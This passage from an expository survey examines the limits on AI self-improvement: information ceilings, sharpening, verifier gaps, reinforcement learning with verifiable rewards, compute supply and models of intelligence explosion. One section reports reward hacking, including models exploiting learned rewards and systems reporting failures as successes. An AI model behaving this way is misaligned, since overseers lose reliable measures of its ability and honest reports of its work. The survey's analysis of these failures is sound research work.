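bits. The subtracted term is the uncertainty that remains. With probability (n − b)/n the learner has not yet found the 1, and the n − b other places are still equally likely. In a list of 1,024 places, the learner has about 0.01 bits after one place, 2.8 after 256, 5.5 after 512 and 8 after 768. After 1,023 places it has all 10 bits, because a 1 that has not turned up must be in the last place.

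Zenil and colleagues generalise this to "accessible information", the most information about the thing to be learned that any procedure within a given computing budget can extract from fixed evidence. A larger budget never lowers this quantity, since it still allows every procedure that fitted the smaller one. But the quantity never exceeds the information in the evidence, so two learners with the same evidence have the same upper limit, even if one finds the rule behind the data and the other never does. A learner can get closer to that limit by searching longer or representing the evidence differently, but it needs new observations to raise it.

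Mahoney's logarithmic bound also places little limit on what a self-rewriting program can do. It limits how fast the program's shortest description can grow, but description length is a poor guide to ability. *Complexity and Intelligence* points out that random noise has the highest complexity of all, while a short interpreter can run any program supplied as data. Description length also doesn't measure running time. A program that searches a sorted list of a million names from the top may need a million steps, whereas one that repeatedly halves the list needs about 20 and is roughly the same length. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* also makes this objection, arguing that even if a machine can simulate its successor, the successor, once built, can run much faster than the simulation.

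### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* how a language model could extract more from information it already has. A model can easily compute the probability it gives to a response, but finding its most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case. Choosing the most likely word at each step can miss it. Suppose a model starts its answer with "A" 60% of the time and then picks evenly among ten endings, and otherwise starts with "B" and always ends the same way. Choosing the most likely word each time leads the model to start with "A" and produce an answer with a 6% probability, although the "B" answer has a 40% probability.

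Sharpening trains the model to give its highest-scoring responses directly. The simplest version has five steps:

1. Collect a set of prompts, such as mathematics questions.
2. Sample N responses to each prompt from the starting model.
3. Score every response by self-reward. The theory uses the logarithm of the probability that the starting model gives to the whole response.
4. Keep the highest-scoring response to each prompt.
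5. Train the model on the responses kept, so that it tends to produce them on the first attempt.

None of these steps checks whether a response is true. Sharpening shifts the model towards the answers that already have the highest probability under it, so accuracy rises only if those answers tend to be correct.

The amount of sampling required depends on coverage, the probability that the starting model gives to its best response. Huang and colleagues measure coverage with a coefficient C, the average over prompts of 1 divided by that probability, so a higher C means worse coverage. If the probability is 1 in 100 on every prompt, C is 100. If it is 1 in 2 on half the prompts and 1 in 1,000 on the rest, C is 501, because the low-probability prompts dominate the average.

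Their lower bound concerns a method that must sharpen any model in a class Π, failing on at most a share ε of prompts. For some such classes, the method needs at least

C log|Π| / (ε²(1 + log(C/ε)))

samples, up to a constant factor. In the classes that the proof constructs, log|Π| grows in step with the logarithm in the denominator, so the number of samples grows in proportion to C/ε². Coverage ten times worse means ten times as many samples, and halving the share of failures takes four times as many.

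The bound assumes that a method can draw prompts, sample the same number of responses to each and see the probability of every response, but can't inspect the model's weights. It is also a worst-case bound, so it need not hold for the models a developer has. The five-step procedure comes close to the bound, so no method with the same access can do much better on the hardest classes.

One of two changes that avoid this limit is adaptive sampling, in which the method decides how many responses to draw for a prompt based on those it has already drawn. This lowers the requirement from C/ε² to C/ε. At a failure rate (ε) of 1%, that could reduce it by a factor of about 100, ignoring constants.

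The other change uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward, and adds a bonus for exploring unfamiliar responses. The formula then replaces coverage with a measure of how much the probability of one response reveals about the others, so the method gains only if the class of models has that kind of structure. The proof also assumes that the best response beats every other by a fixed margin, and that the method can look up the probability of any response, including ones it has not sampled. For a simple family of models with d adjustable numbers, coverage can become exponentially worse as d grows, while the number of samples needed for exploration grows only as a power of d. Huang and colleagues call this example stylised, because anyone who could read the d numbers could sharpen the model by rescaling them.

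Their experiments used small and medium-sized models on mathematics, science and logic questions. Picking the most probable of up to 50 samples beat a single random sample for every combination of model and task, but it beat picking the most probable word at each step for only some combinations. The gains usually levelled off after 10 or 20 samples. Sometimes more samples made the results worse, either because a weak model's probabilities were a poor guide to which answers were correct or because the most probable responses were short ones that skipped the working.

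Training on the selected responses kept some of the gain. Compared with word-by-word choice in the original model, Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose in relative terms by about 19% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 12% on logic questions and by 2% on school arithmetic. Mistral-7B gained about 9% on MATH, with a large margin of error. These figures are somewhat generous because Huang and colleagues chose combinations of model and task that already looked promising and reported the best point in each training run.

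The same experiments suggest that the models were worse at scoring answers than at generating them. Most models produced at least one correct answer to most questions when given 50 samples, so a better judge could have found many more correct answers.

### The gap between generating and verifying

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how well a model judges its own answers. Its generation–verification gap is the accuracy of a model's answers after the model has filtered or reweighted them by its own scores, minus their accuracy before. The filter in the earlier example, which raised the share of correct answers from 20% to about 71%, would have a gap of about 51 percentage points. The paper also divides the gap by the room for improvement, here 80 points, which gives a relative gap of about 64%. This prevents a model that is already 99% accurate from looking like a poor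 verifier merely because it has one point left to gain.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and had each model score every answer once. The smallest models had no positive gap under nearly all scoring methods, even though they answered some questions correctly. When models reasoned in writing before scoring, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used in their original training. The researchers conjecture that it grows in proportion to the logarithm of that computing power.

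They also paired different models as generator and verifier. A stronger verifier widened the gap and a stronger generator narrowed it, because a better generator's remaining mistakes are harder to spot. Most models could not improve themselves on questions that required recalling facts, as one would expect from the information ceiling.

### Whether the gains compound

Recursive self-improvement would require that the model could gain at least as much in each round as in the one before. Song and colleagues found that the available gain fell to around zero within a few rounds, at a rate that did not depend on the model's capacity, while the variety of the model's answers shrank.

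That loop relied on the model's own judgement. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, tested a loop with a perfect check. A four-billion-parameter model saw two examples of a text transformation, such as reformatting a name or a date, and wrote a short program to perform it. An interpreter ran the program on hidden examples and checked that the outputs matched exactly. Each new version of the model trained only on programs that the previous version had written and the interpreter had confirmed. No larger model took part, but the loop was still open to feedback because the interpreter's results were external information.

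Strozzi compared the generators by pass@K, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in K attempts. When K is small, pass@K mostly reflects the problems a model solves reliably, while a larger K gives more credit for those it solves only rarely. For example, a model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has an 8% chance of solving it at least once in 8 attempts and a 47% chance in 64. Strozzi would have counted the result as compounding if gains accelerated from round to round, or if a trained generator solved more problems in 8 attempts than the starting one did in 64.

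| Generator | Easy tasks, pass@8 | Easy tasks, pass@64 | Hard tasks, pass@8 | Hard tasks, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 46.0% | 68.0% | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 52.5% |

Training improved the generator's results with 8 attempts per problem, but with 64 attempts the trained generator did worse than the starting one in all four independent training runs, on both easy and hard tasks. The gains also shrank between rounds. Averaged over the four runs, pass@8 (the share of problems solved at least once in 8 attempts) rose by 7.2 percentage points in the first round and 1.9 in the second on easy tasks, and by 5.1 and then 2.8 on hard tasks. A problem that the generator never solves adds nothing to the next training set, so this kind of training makes rare successes common without teaching the model to solve the remaining problems.

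Better selection was subject to the same limit. Strozzi trained a second copy of the model as a critic to choose among programs that fitted the visible examples. In one test, the critic chose a correct program for 42.5% of tasks, compared with 33.5% for a simple choice among the same candidates. The generator had produced a correct program for only 44% of the tasks, so even a perfect critic would have gained only another 1.5 percentage points.

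Whether the trained generator is more capable depends on how it will be used. If checking is exact and takes negligible effort, the starting generator is better, because a user can run 64 attempts and keep a correct one. If nobody can tell which attempt is right, the trained generator is better, because the reliability of each attempt matters more than the range of problems that many attempts could solve. The experiment covers one model, one small programming language and two rounds of training. Strozzi adds that the lack of compounding may come from this training method, which rewards correct programs and never encourages exploration.

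### Whether reinforcement learning exceeds the base model

Researchers disagree about whether the same limit applies to larger-scale reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers to mathematics or coding problems and the model learns from the results. Strozzi summarises the two main positions. Yue and colleagues (2025) tested several model families and training algorithms and found that trained models beat their base models when each had few attempts but lost when each had many. The base models could also already have sampled the trained models' successful solutions. ProRL (2025) trained for much longer on more varied tasks and reported gains at every number of attempts. Its trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed every time.

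Strozzi warns that such failures can be due to chance in small samples. In the string experiment, some task types had a success rate of zero when only three to five examples were tested, but 5% to 38% in larger samples. Similarly, a model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 72% chance of failing 32 times in a row.

Newer work focuses on how training could go further. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the standard method gets no signal from problems the model never solves, which are the ones that most require new kinds of reasoning. It favours a curriculum, a planned sequence of tasks, to overcome this. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can practise small steps it sometimes gets right, then combine them into solutions it did not produce before.

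The line between sharpening and new ability is less clear when a problem takes many steps. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, independently. It solves the whole problem in about 0.1% of attempts and has a 6% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64). If practice on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it solves the problem in 35% of single attempts. Judged by pass@64, the model has gained a new ability, even though it could already do each step half the time.

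A plateau can also result from the training procedure. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) started with a model that had stopped improving under standard reinforcement learning. They continued training it in a loop where a verifier criticised its attempts and the model tried again, with a reward if the final answer matched the known one. On problems the original model had failed in all 32 attempts, first-attempt accuracy rose from 10.7% to 14.7%. On somewhat easier problems, it rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. The same number of extra standard training steps produced no gain.

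During training, the verifier saw reference solutions, which are external information. But when the model criticised its own work without reference solutions, average first-attempt accuracy still rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, close to the 31.2% reached with the trained verifier. This version used only the known answers that standard training had also used, so the earlier plateau was not the limit of what the model could learn from them. These figures measure only first attempts, so they don't show whether the model can now solve problems that its predecessor could not have solved even in many attempts.

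## Where new information comes from

The interpreter in Strozzi's experiment and the known answers in Wu and Raghunathan's training supplied information that the model could not compute from its own state. Learning systems get external information mainly from game rules, proof checkers, program execution, experiments and users. These sources differ in what a system can learn from them, the resources each answer requires and how they fail.

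### AlphaZero and the rules of chess

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing a human game, which makes it look like a closed system. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe its training loop:

1. A neural network, which starts with random weights, estimates how promising each move is and who is likely to win.
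2. A search program uses these estimates to look ahead and choose moves for both sides.
3. When the game ends, the rules score it as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win.
4. Training moves the network's predictions closer to the actual result, and its choice of moves closer to what the search preferred.
5. The updated network plays the next games.

The program generated every game, but not the rules that decided the results. If the network's own prediction had counted as the result, the network would have had no error to correct, however badly it played.

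AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. In a later match of 100 games, it won 28 and drew the rest. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and 64 to train the networks. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) gives a total of about 44 million chess games over nine hours. A chess game has three possible results, so each result carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, and all the results together supplied at most about 70 million bits.

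The rules determine the best move in every position, just as the published hash determined the key in the secret-key example. But a real learner still has to work to find that move.

A game's rules always determine the result correctly because they define winning, but they carry no information about anything outside that game. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each of chess, shogi and Go, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

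### Proofs, programs, experiments and users

A proof checker confirms that each step of a derivation follows from the ones before. Chen and colleagues point out that a loop with a sound checker can run indefinitely without accepting a false improvement. The main drawback is that someone must first state the problem in a formal language, and a mistake in the translation can lead to a valid proof of the wrong statement. A rejected proof also provides little information, because the statement may still be true.

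Running a program usually takes little compute and works for many more tasks, but tests cover only some of the program's possible inputs. A sorting function that has memorised the two lists in its test suite will pass both tests but fail to sort any other list. Tests can also reject good work. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) mentions attempts that fail only because the model called a tool incorrectly or did not put its answer in the required format.

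Experiments can reveal facts about the physical world that nobody has recorded, but Chen and colleagues describe physical checks as expensive, noisy and slow. An instrument that is wrong as often as the witness to the coin toss supplies at most 0.53 bits per yes-or-no reading, or 194 bits a year at one reading a day. Repeating a measurement reduces random error but does not correct a badly calibrated instrument. A learner can also misread good data. In a study cited by Chen and colleagues, AI agents tried to rediscover physical laws in a simulation, and some reached the right answer while defending a mechanism that their own data contradicted.

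Users can tell a system what they wanted by correcting an answer, rephrasing a request or giving up. A test suite contains this information only if somebody has already written it down. Giving feedback takes users' time, and they may approve a confident answer that is wrong, so a system trained on approval may learn to produce more such answers. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, note that users routinely criticise chatbots' answers. However, the critiques in their experiments came from an automated judge, so the results do not show how much real users' comments would help.

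### How much information a reward carries

The average information in a pass/fail result is its entropy, which reaches a maximum of 1 bit when half the attempts pass. When only 1% pass, a success carries about 6.6 bits, but a failure carries only about 0.014 bits because the learner expected it, so the average is about 0.08 bits. The blog post *bits per sample* compares pass/fail feedback with showing the learner the correct answer, which supplies −log₂ p bits if the learner had given that answer a probability of p.

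| Chance of passing | Bits from a pass/fail result | Bits from seeing the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 | 16.6 |

Each game's result is most informative when the chance of winning is near 50%. The post uses this to explain why self-play works well, since an opponent of about equal strength keeps the chance there.

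Common training methods can lose even the little information that rare successes provide. GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, samples several attempts at each problem and compares each reward with the group's average. If all N attempts get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. When each attempt passes with probability p, the chance of this is pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ. With eight attempts, it is below 1% when half of attempts pass, but 92% when only 1% pass. In one experiment in *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025), a model rewarded only for exact matches had an average reward of essentially zero throughout 100,000 attempts. With a graded reward for answers of similar meaning, the average rose from about 0.1 to between 0.35 and 0.5, though a higher similarity score does not necessarily mean more exact matches.

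Long tasks provide even less information per token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that ordinary training on text offers about 3 bits per token (a word or part of a word) once it is well under way. A pass/fail reward offers at most 1 bit for an attempt that may run to 10,000 tokens, or to a million on the longest tasks. These figures are upper limits, so they do not measure how much a model learns from either kind of training.

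An error trace can contain much more information than "fail". *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) shows a trace that includes a division by zero error, the line where it happened and the input that caused it. If the crash was equally likely to be on any of 128 lines, the line number alone provides 7 bits of information, although the mistake that caused the crash may be on another line.

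The method gives the model its failed attempt again, together with the trace. Training then shifts the model's original word-by-word probabilities towards the ones it gives after seeing the trace. On competitive programming problems, an eight-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO that learned only from rewards. It also matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts. Some of this advantage came from the method rather than the traces. On science and tool-use tasks that returned only a reward, the method still beat GRPO by 70.2% to 66.6%, using successful attempts as feedback on failed ones.

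Wu and Raghunathan measured how much comments help a model beyond telling it whether its solution is right. They always told the model correctly whether each solution was right and varied only the comments. On hard problems, comments from an untrained model raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points over a bare notice that the solution appeared to be wrong, and comments from a trained verifier added another 3.2 points. The untrained model had seen no reference solution, so its comments helped by making better use of existing information.

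### Why a few bits can redirect a large model

A reward can select a behaviour without describing it. Choosing one of 1,024 finished manuals takes only 10 bits, however long the manuals are. Similarly, a pretrained model can already produce many kinds of answer, and rewards can make the successful kinds more common.

*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates how much information such training could supply. One run used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so at one bit per attempt it could supply at most about 320,000 bits. The same calculation gives 5.3 million bits for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model. In the company's experiments, adjusting a small add-on to the model worked as well as adjusting all its weights. The smallest add-on had about three million parameters, for a model with eight billion.

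In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes (208 bits), and left the rest of a model with about 7.6 billion parameters unchanged. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, rose from 76% to 91%. The update was too small to store the answers to the 7,500 training problems. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same technique to compress what a model learned and so prove guarantees about its performance on new problems.

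The real gain on GSM8K may be less than four points, because the untrained model scores 88.2% in another table of the same paper. Morris and colleagues also acknowledge that this family of models may have seen similar problems in its original training. Training 13 numbers raised accuracy on MATH500, a harder set, from 64.6% to 74.6%.

Imitating worked solutions was less effective with so few trainable parameters, and reached only 83% on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues suggest that a worked solution does not show which of its features matter, so the model must also learn incidental wording. When the model is trained with rewards, features that lead to success recur among the successful attempts, while irrelevant ones cancel out over many samples.

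*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, which describes itself as speculative, argues that rewards can move a model a short distance in a precise direction but supply far too few bits to teach it a language from scratch. Developers therefore first train the model on examples that resemble the task, until it succeeds often enough to learn from rewards. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative conjectures that the shortage of information mainly limits breadth, so a model may become very good at the tasks it trains on without improving much at others.

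### Schaul's conditions and the status of the critic

Schaul imagines a sealed system watched by an observer whose opinion never reaches the agent inside. The agent's performance can keep improving if three conditions hold:

- **Feedback:** the signals inside the system must be informative enough to learn from and must continue to match what the observer wants.
- **Coverage:** the agent's experience must include everything the observer cares about. Accurate feedback is no help if the agent never tries the right behaviour.
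- **Scale:** the agent needs enough memory and computing power. Schaul treats this as a temporary constraint, on the assumption that computing power keeps growing.

Schaul thought in 2024 that no existing way of training language models met the feedback condition. Predicting the next word ties a model to real text, but a good prediction is not always a useful answer. Human judgements measure usefulness better but have to come from outside the system. Developers can train a reward model on stored judgements and include it in the closed system, but the agent may then learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Learning from rewards can correct the agent's behaviour but not errors in the rewards. As a remedy, Schaul proposed using many narrow language games, each with a reliable score.

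His system receives no outside data, but it contains a critic, such as the proof checker in his mathematical example. The critic's verdicts come from outside the agent but not from outside the system, which contained the checker's rules from the start. The system is therefore still limited in what it can learn about the outside world. It could keep proving new theorems without learning facts such as the price of bread.

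A reward model trained on human judgements is a less reliable critic. Even if developers freeze it so that its scores stay external to the agent, those scores reflect only the judgements people had made by then.

### Gains depend on the verifier

Chen and colleagues rank feedback by reliability, from strongest to weakest:

1. Proof checkers and other formal verifiers
2. Program execution, including tests and compilers
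3. Learned judges, such as reward models and language models that grade answers
4. The model's own confidence or the agreement among its answers

The weaker signals cover more kinds of tasks. Chen and colleagues found that self-improvement was generally stronger where the signal ranked higher, but they call this a qualitative pattern in the literature and "not a measured law".

Wu and Raghunathan provide more direct evidence. They took science questions that an eight-billion-parameter model had failed on every attempt in an initial test and let it revise its answers using a verifier's comments. Accuracy was 1.5% without a verifier, 2.1% with an untrained one and 21% with a trained one. A model about 30 times larger reached only 8% without a verifier. The verifier had been trained using reference solutions, so some of the gain came from external information introduced during that training.

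*Verifier–Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that on tasks without checkable answers, a better verifier helps only if the candidate answers differ in quality. Suppose a model writes two answers to each request, and exactly one is adequate 40% of the time. Choosing at random picks the adequate answer in half of those cases. A verifier that picks it in 75% of them raises the overall share of adequate answers by 10 percentage points. If the two answers are always equal in quality, even a perfect verifier can't raise that share.

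A little outside checking may also be enough to restart a stalled loop. Chen and colleagues describe a study called Mirror Loop, in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds. The amount of new content in each revision fell by 55%. A single verification step in the third round led the models to add more new content again.

### When the score rises and the ability does not

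A learner that optimises a score can exploit any difference between that score and the ability it is supposed to measure. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Gao and colleagues in which models trained against a learned reward improved at first, but with further training the true quality of their answers fell while the reward kept rising.

Training can reward errors even when a model isn't deliberately cheating. In another study that Chen and colleagues cite, Tan and colleagues found that if a model's confidence determines its reward, training strengthens the mistakes it is most confident about. Models that learn from agreement among their own answers about an image can score well while ignoring the image. Rewards for completing tasks have also led systems to report failures as successes.

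Xu and colleagues warn that a verifier's mistake can make the current answer worse and also harm later tasks if the system stores the bad revision as a lesson. Their method therefore tests each new verifier on pairs of answers that differ in one known flaw, and ranks verifiers by their accuracy on the type of flaw each detects worst.

Wu and Raghunathan observed the problem in their revision loop. Over successive rounds, an untrained verifier gave the model's solutions higher and higher scores, but the accuracy of those solutions hardly changed. Wu and Raghunathan could detect this only by comparing the solutions with the known answers.

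## Fixed hardware and the supply of computing power

A learner with all the relevant data and feedback can still stall for lack of computing power. AlphaZero, for example, needed thousands of chips to learn to play chess well from the rules.

People hold hardware fixed for two reasons. Some argue that improvement must end because no machine can grow forever. That argument depends on how far present hardware is from its limits and how fast the supply of computing power grows. Economists fix hardware to estimate how much AI could advance through better software alone before more chips arrive. Their models can be informative even while companies keep installing chips.

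### Faster computation and greater intelligence

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) distinguishes a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion. He imagines a virtual world whose inhabitants are software. If extra computing power speeds up the inhabitants and their surroundings equally, they make the same decisions in the same order. They could notice the change only by looking at the outside world, which would seem to slow down.

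Speeding up only the agent gives it more time to think about each observation, so its decisions should improve. Hutter suspects that this improvement has a limit, because a given amount of information supports only so much useful thought. Speeding up only the environment gives the agent more information for each decision but less time to consider it.

In chess, a much faster computer may look only slightly further ahead. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so a program that examines every continuation must do about 35 times as much work to look one move further. A computer 1,000 times faster would extend its search by only about two moves. Real chess programs search further on the same hardware by ignoring unpromising moves, but that gain comes from a better algorithm.

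Hutter also asks whether intelligence has a maximum, using a formal measure that averages an agent's performance over all the environments it might face and gives simpler environments more weight. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and the highest belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer can run exactly. This bound does not by itself rule out an explosion, because the score I can be rescaled to 1/(1 − I), which turns 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into 10, 100 and 1,000. Hutter finds the original scale more natural for chess, though he allows that tiny differences near the top could decide which agent wins a contest. He judges an intelligence explosion implausible if computing resources stay fixed, even with better algorithms, but does not prove it.

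### The physical limits

Rolf Landauer's limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. It equals k_B T ln 2, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Hans Bremermann and Seth Lloyd each derived a limit on computing speed. Bremermann combined Einstein's formula for the energy of a mass, mc², with Planck's constant, h, and concluded that a computer of mass m can process at most about mc²/h bits per second. For one kilogram, this is 1.4 × 10⁵⁰. Lloyd counted an operation as a change between two quantum states that a measurement can reliably tell apart. His limit for one kilogram is four times as high, at about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. To reach either limit, a computer would have to use all the energy of its mass for computing.

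Nvidia's H100, a chip that AI companies used widely in 2024, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and draws about 700 watts. Each operation therefore takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 240 million times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. That ratio overstates the room for improvement, because multiplying two 16-bit numbers involves many logical steps. If each operation has to erase 1,000 bits, the chip uses about 240,000 times the minimum. Closing that gap would take 18 doublings of energy efficiency, or 36 years at one doubling every two years. A kilogram of hardware that performed 10¹⁵ operations per second would be much further from Lloyd's speed limit, which is about 5 × 10³⁵ times higher.

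Landauer's limit applies only to erased bits, so a computer that could run its steps backwards might in principle use less energy. Engineering limits will probably matter long before physical ones do. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) includes cooling, memory and bandwidth as well as power among the ceilings on improvement. For example, if a chip must read 100 gigabytes of weights to produce each token and its memory delivers 3,000 gigabytes per second, it can't produce more than 30 tokens per second for a single user, however fast its arithmetic.

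### Growth in the supply

Real laboratories do not have fixed hardware for long. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the computing power used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold each year. At the lower rate, it doubles every six months. It grows by less than a fifth over six weeks, so assuming fixed hardware is a fair approximation for that period, but it grows 64-fold over three years.

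Electricity use grows more slowly than training compute. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, estimate that AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and that its demand had grown by about 15% per year over the previous five years. Total electricity consumption grew by about 3% per year. Their growth figure for AI comes from the capacity of data centres in general, so it probably includes much computing unrelated to AI. Training compute can grow faster than electricity use because chips become more efficient and companies can use more of them for one training run, or keep the run going for longer.

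Spending on training also competes with spending on research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, rely on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on computing for research as on training in 2024. They also find that the price of computation fell sharply relative to wages at leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024, so a given budget bought far more computation.

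### Better results from unchanged weights

A model can also improve its results without further training by using more inference compute, the computing power used to run a trained model. It can make several attempts, revise a draft or search through partial solutions. Chen and colleagues cite work by Snell and colleagues showing that extra inference compute can raise performance more than using the same amount of compute on a larger model.

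Extra attempts bring diminishing returns. If a model solves a problem in 10% of independent attempts, it has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight attempts and a 99.9% chance in 64. The first seven extra attempts add 47 percentage points, while the next 56 add about 43. Across a varied set of problems, later attempts mostly go to the ones the model rarely or never solves. The gains can also level off early if the model has to pick the best attempt itself, as they did in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

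Revision also has limits. Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation, with nine language models and seven language pairs, in which revising the drafts mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and improved faithfulness to the original less. The revised texts became more like what the revising model would have written anyway.

Better software reduces the computation each attempt needs. Tadepalli uses an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues (2025) that the inference compute needed for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell about 3.2-fold per year after allowing for better hardware. At that rate, the same chips could answer about ten times as many questions after two years. The estimate comes from a small set of openly available models over a short period.

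A system can also keep what it learns outside the model. Chen and colleagues use "harness" for everything around the model in an agent, including its instructions, tools and stored notes. Suppose an agent learns from a failed test that a program expects dates in a certain format, and writes this down. In its next session it reads the note and avoids the mistake, although its weights have not changed. A theorem that limits what a fixed set of weights can do in one attempt does not limit this system, because the note contains external information and the agent can make more attempts.

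Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that an agent could keep improving for long by repeatedly redesigning its own harness while the model inside stayed the same. He expects some improvement and then a plateau.

### When software progress speeds up

Software-only acceleration is AI progress that speeds itself up while the stock of hardware stays fixed. Ord studies the growth patterns that such feedback could produce. Let A be a measure of an AI system's capability and f(A) the rate at which it rises:

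dA/dt = f(A)

The doubling times show how the pattern depends on f. The table below uses constants for which the first doubling takes one year.

| Rate of improvement proportional to | Years taken by the first four doublings | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| √A | 1, 1.41, 2, 2.83 | Slower than exponential |
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Exponential |
| A log A, starting from A = 2 | 1, 0.58, 0.42, 0.32 | Faster than exponential, but finite at every date |
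| A² | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | Unbounded after two years |

Doublings get faster in both of the last two rows, but only A² produces infinite growth in finite time, because its doubling times add up to two years. The doubling times for A log A shrink so slowly that their sum grows without limit.

Ord gives a general test. A small gain dA takes time dA/f(A), so the time needed to grow from A₀ without limit is

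t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If the integral is finite, capability passes every level before t*. The integral is 1/A₀ for f(A) = A² and infinite for f(A) = A or f(A) = A log A. Ord's account does not require believing that a real system will become infinitely capable. An equation with a finite integral may describe a rapid rise well for a while and then stop fitting.

Jafari and colleagues examine the case in which capability I rises at a rate of at least aIᵖ. If p is greater than 1, growth becomes unbounded no later than

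I₀¹⁻ᵖ/(a(p − 1))

where I₀ is the starting capability. With a = 0.5 per year and I₀ = 1, the latest date is two years away if p = 2 and 20 years away if p = 1.1. If p is 1 or less and a stays bounded, capability remains finite at every date. They propose estimating p from a company's records, by measuring how quickly the rate of improvement rises as capability rises.

Ord's analysis implies that such an estimate is only weak evidence about what happens later, because the integral depends on f at every level up to infinity, while p is measured over a limited range. The estimate also depends on the choice of scale. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo, the standard rating system, which gives a p of 0. But Elo is logarithmic, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially, which gives a p of 1. Jafari and colleagues claim that their exponent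 does not depend on how one rescales the benchmark losses, but this example suggests that it can.

### Why the length of a cycle matters

These equations treat improvement as continuous. In practice, a person or an AI system has to design a successor, train it and put it to work before it can contribute to the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time.

Suppose capability, A, starts at 1 and each cycle adds A² to it. Over five cycles it rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. If each cycle takes six months, capability reaches about three million after two and a half years, whereas the continuous equation with the same rule becomes infinite at six months. A fixed cycle length keeps capability finite at every date, because only finitely many cycles fit into the time available and each adds a finite amount.

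Infinite growth in finite time is possible only if the cycles shorten fast enough for their total length to be finite. If they take one year, then six months, then three months and so on, infinitely many fit into two years, and capability would become unbounded even if each cycle added just one unit. If the nth cycle takes 1/n years instead, the system completes about 12,000 cycles in ten years, and only finitely many by any later date. Ord proves that stepwise growth becomes unbounded in finite time exactly when the cycle lengths have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite one.

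In a model Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985, AI systems do research on making computers faster and run on the computers they improve. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the systems then work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. However, each doubling requires faster hardware, which factories take time to produce.

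Ord thinks it very unlikely that cycles can become arbitrarily short. Redesigning a harness may take seconds, but applying better training methods to a new model takes months, and developing new chipmaking technology can take decades. He expects growth to accelerate while AI takes over research and the cycles shorten. Once the cycles reach their minimum length, growth could continue exponentially at a much higher rate.

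*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, examines the same problem for fixed hardware. It identifies two main obstacles: fixed computing power limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation could take months. It concludes that both would slow progress but that plausible ways around them exist. Faster training could speed up progress considerably, but by Ord's result, unbounded growth would require training times to keep falling towards zero.

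### Whether research labour can replace computing power

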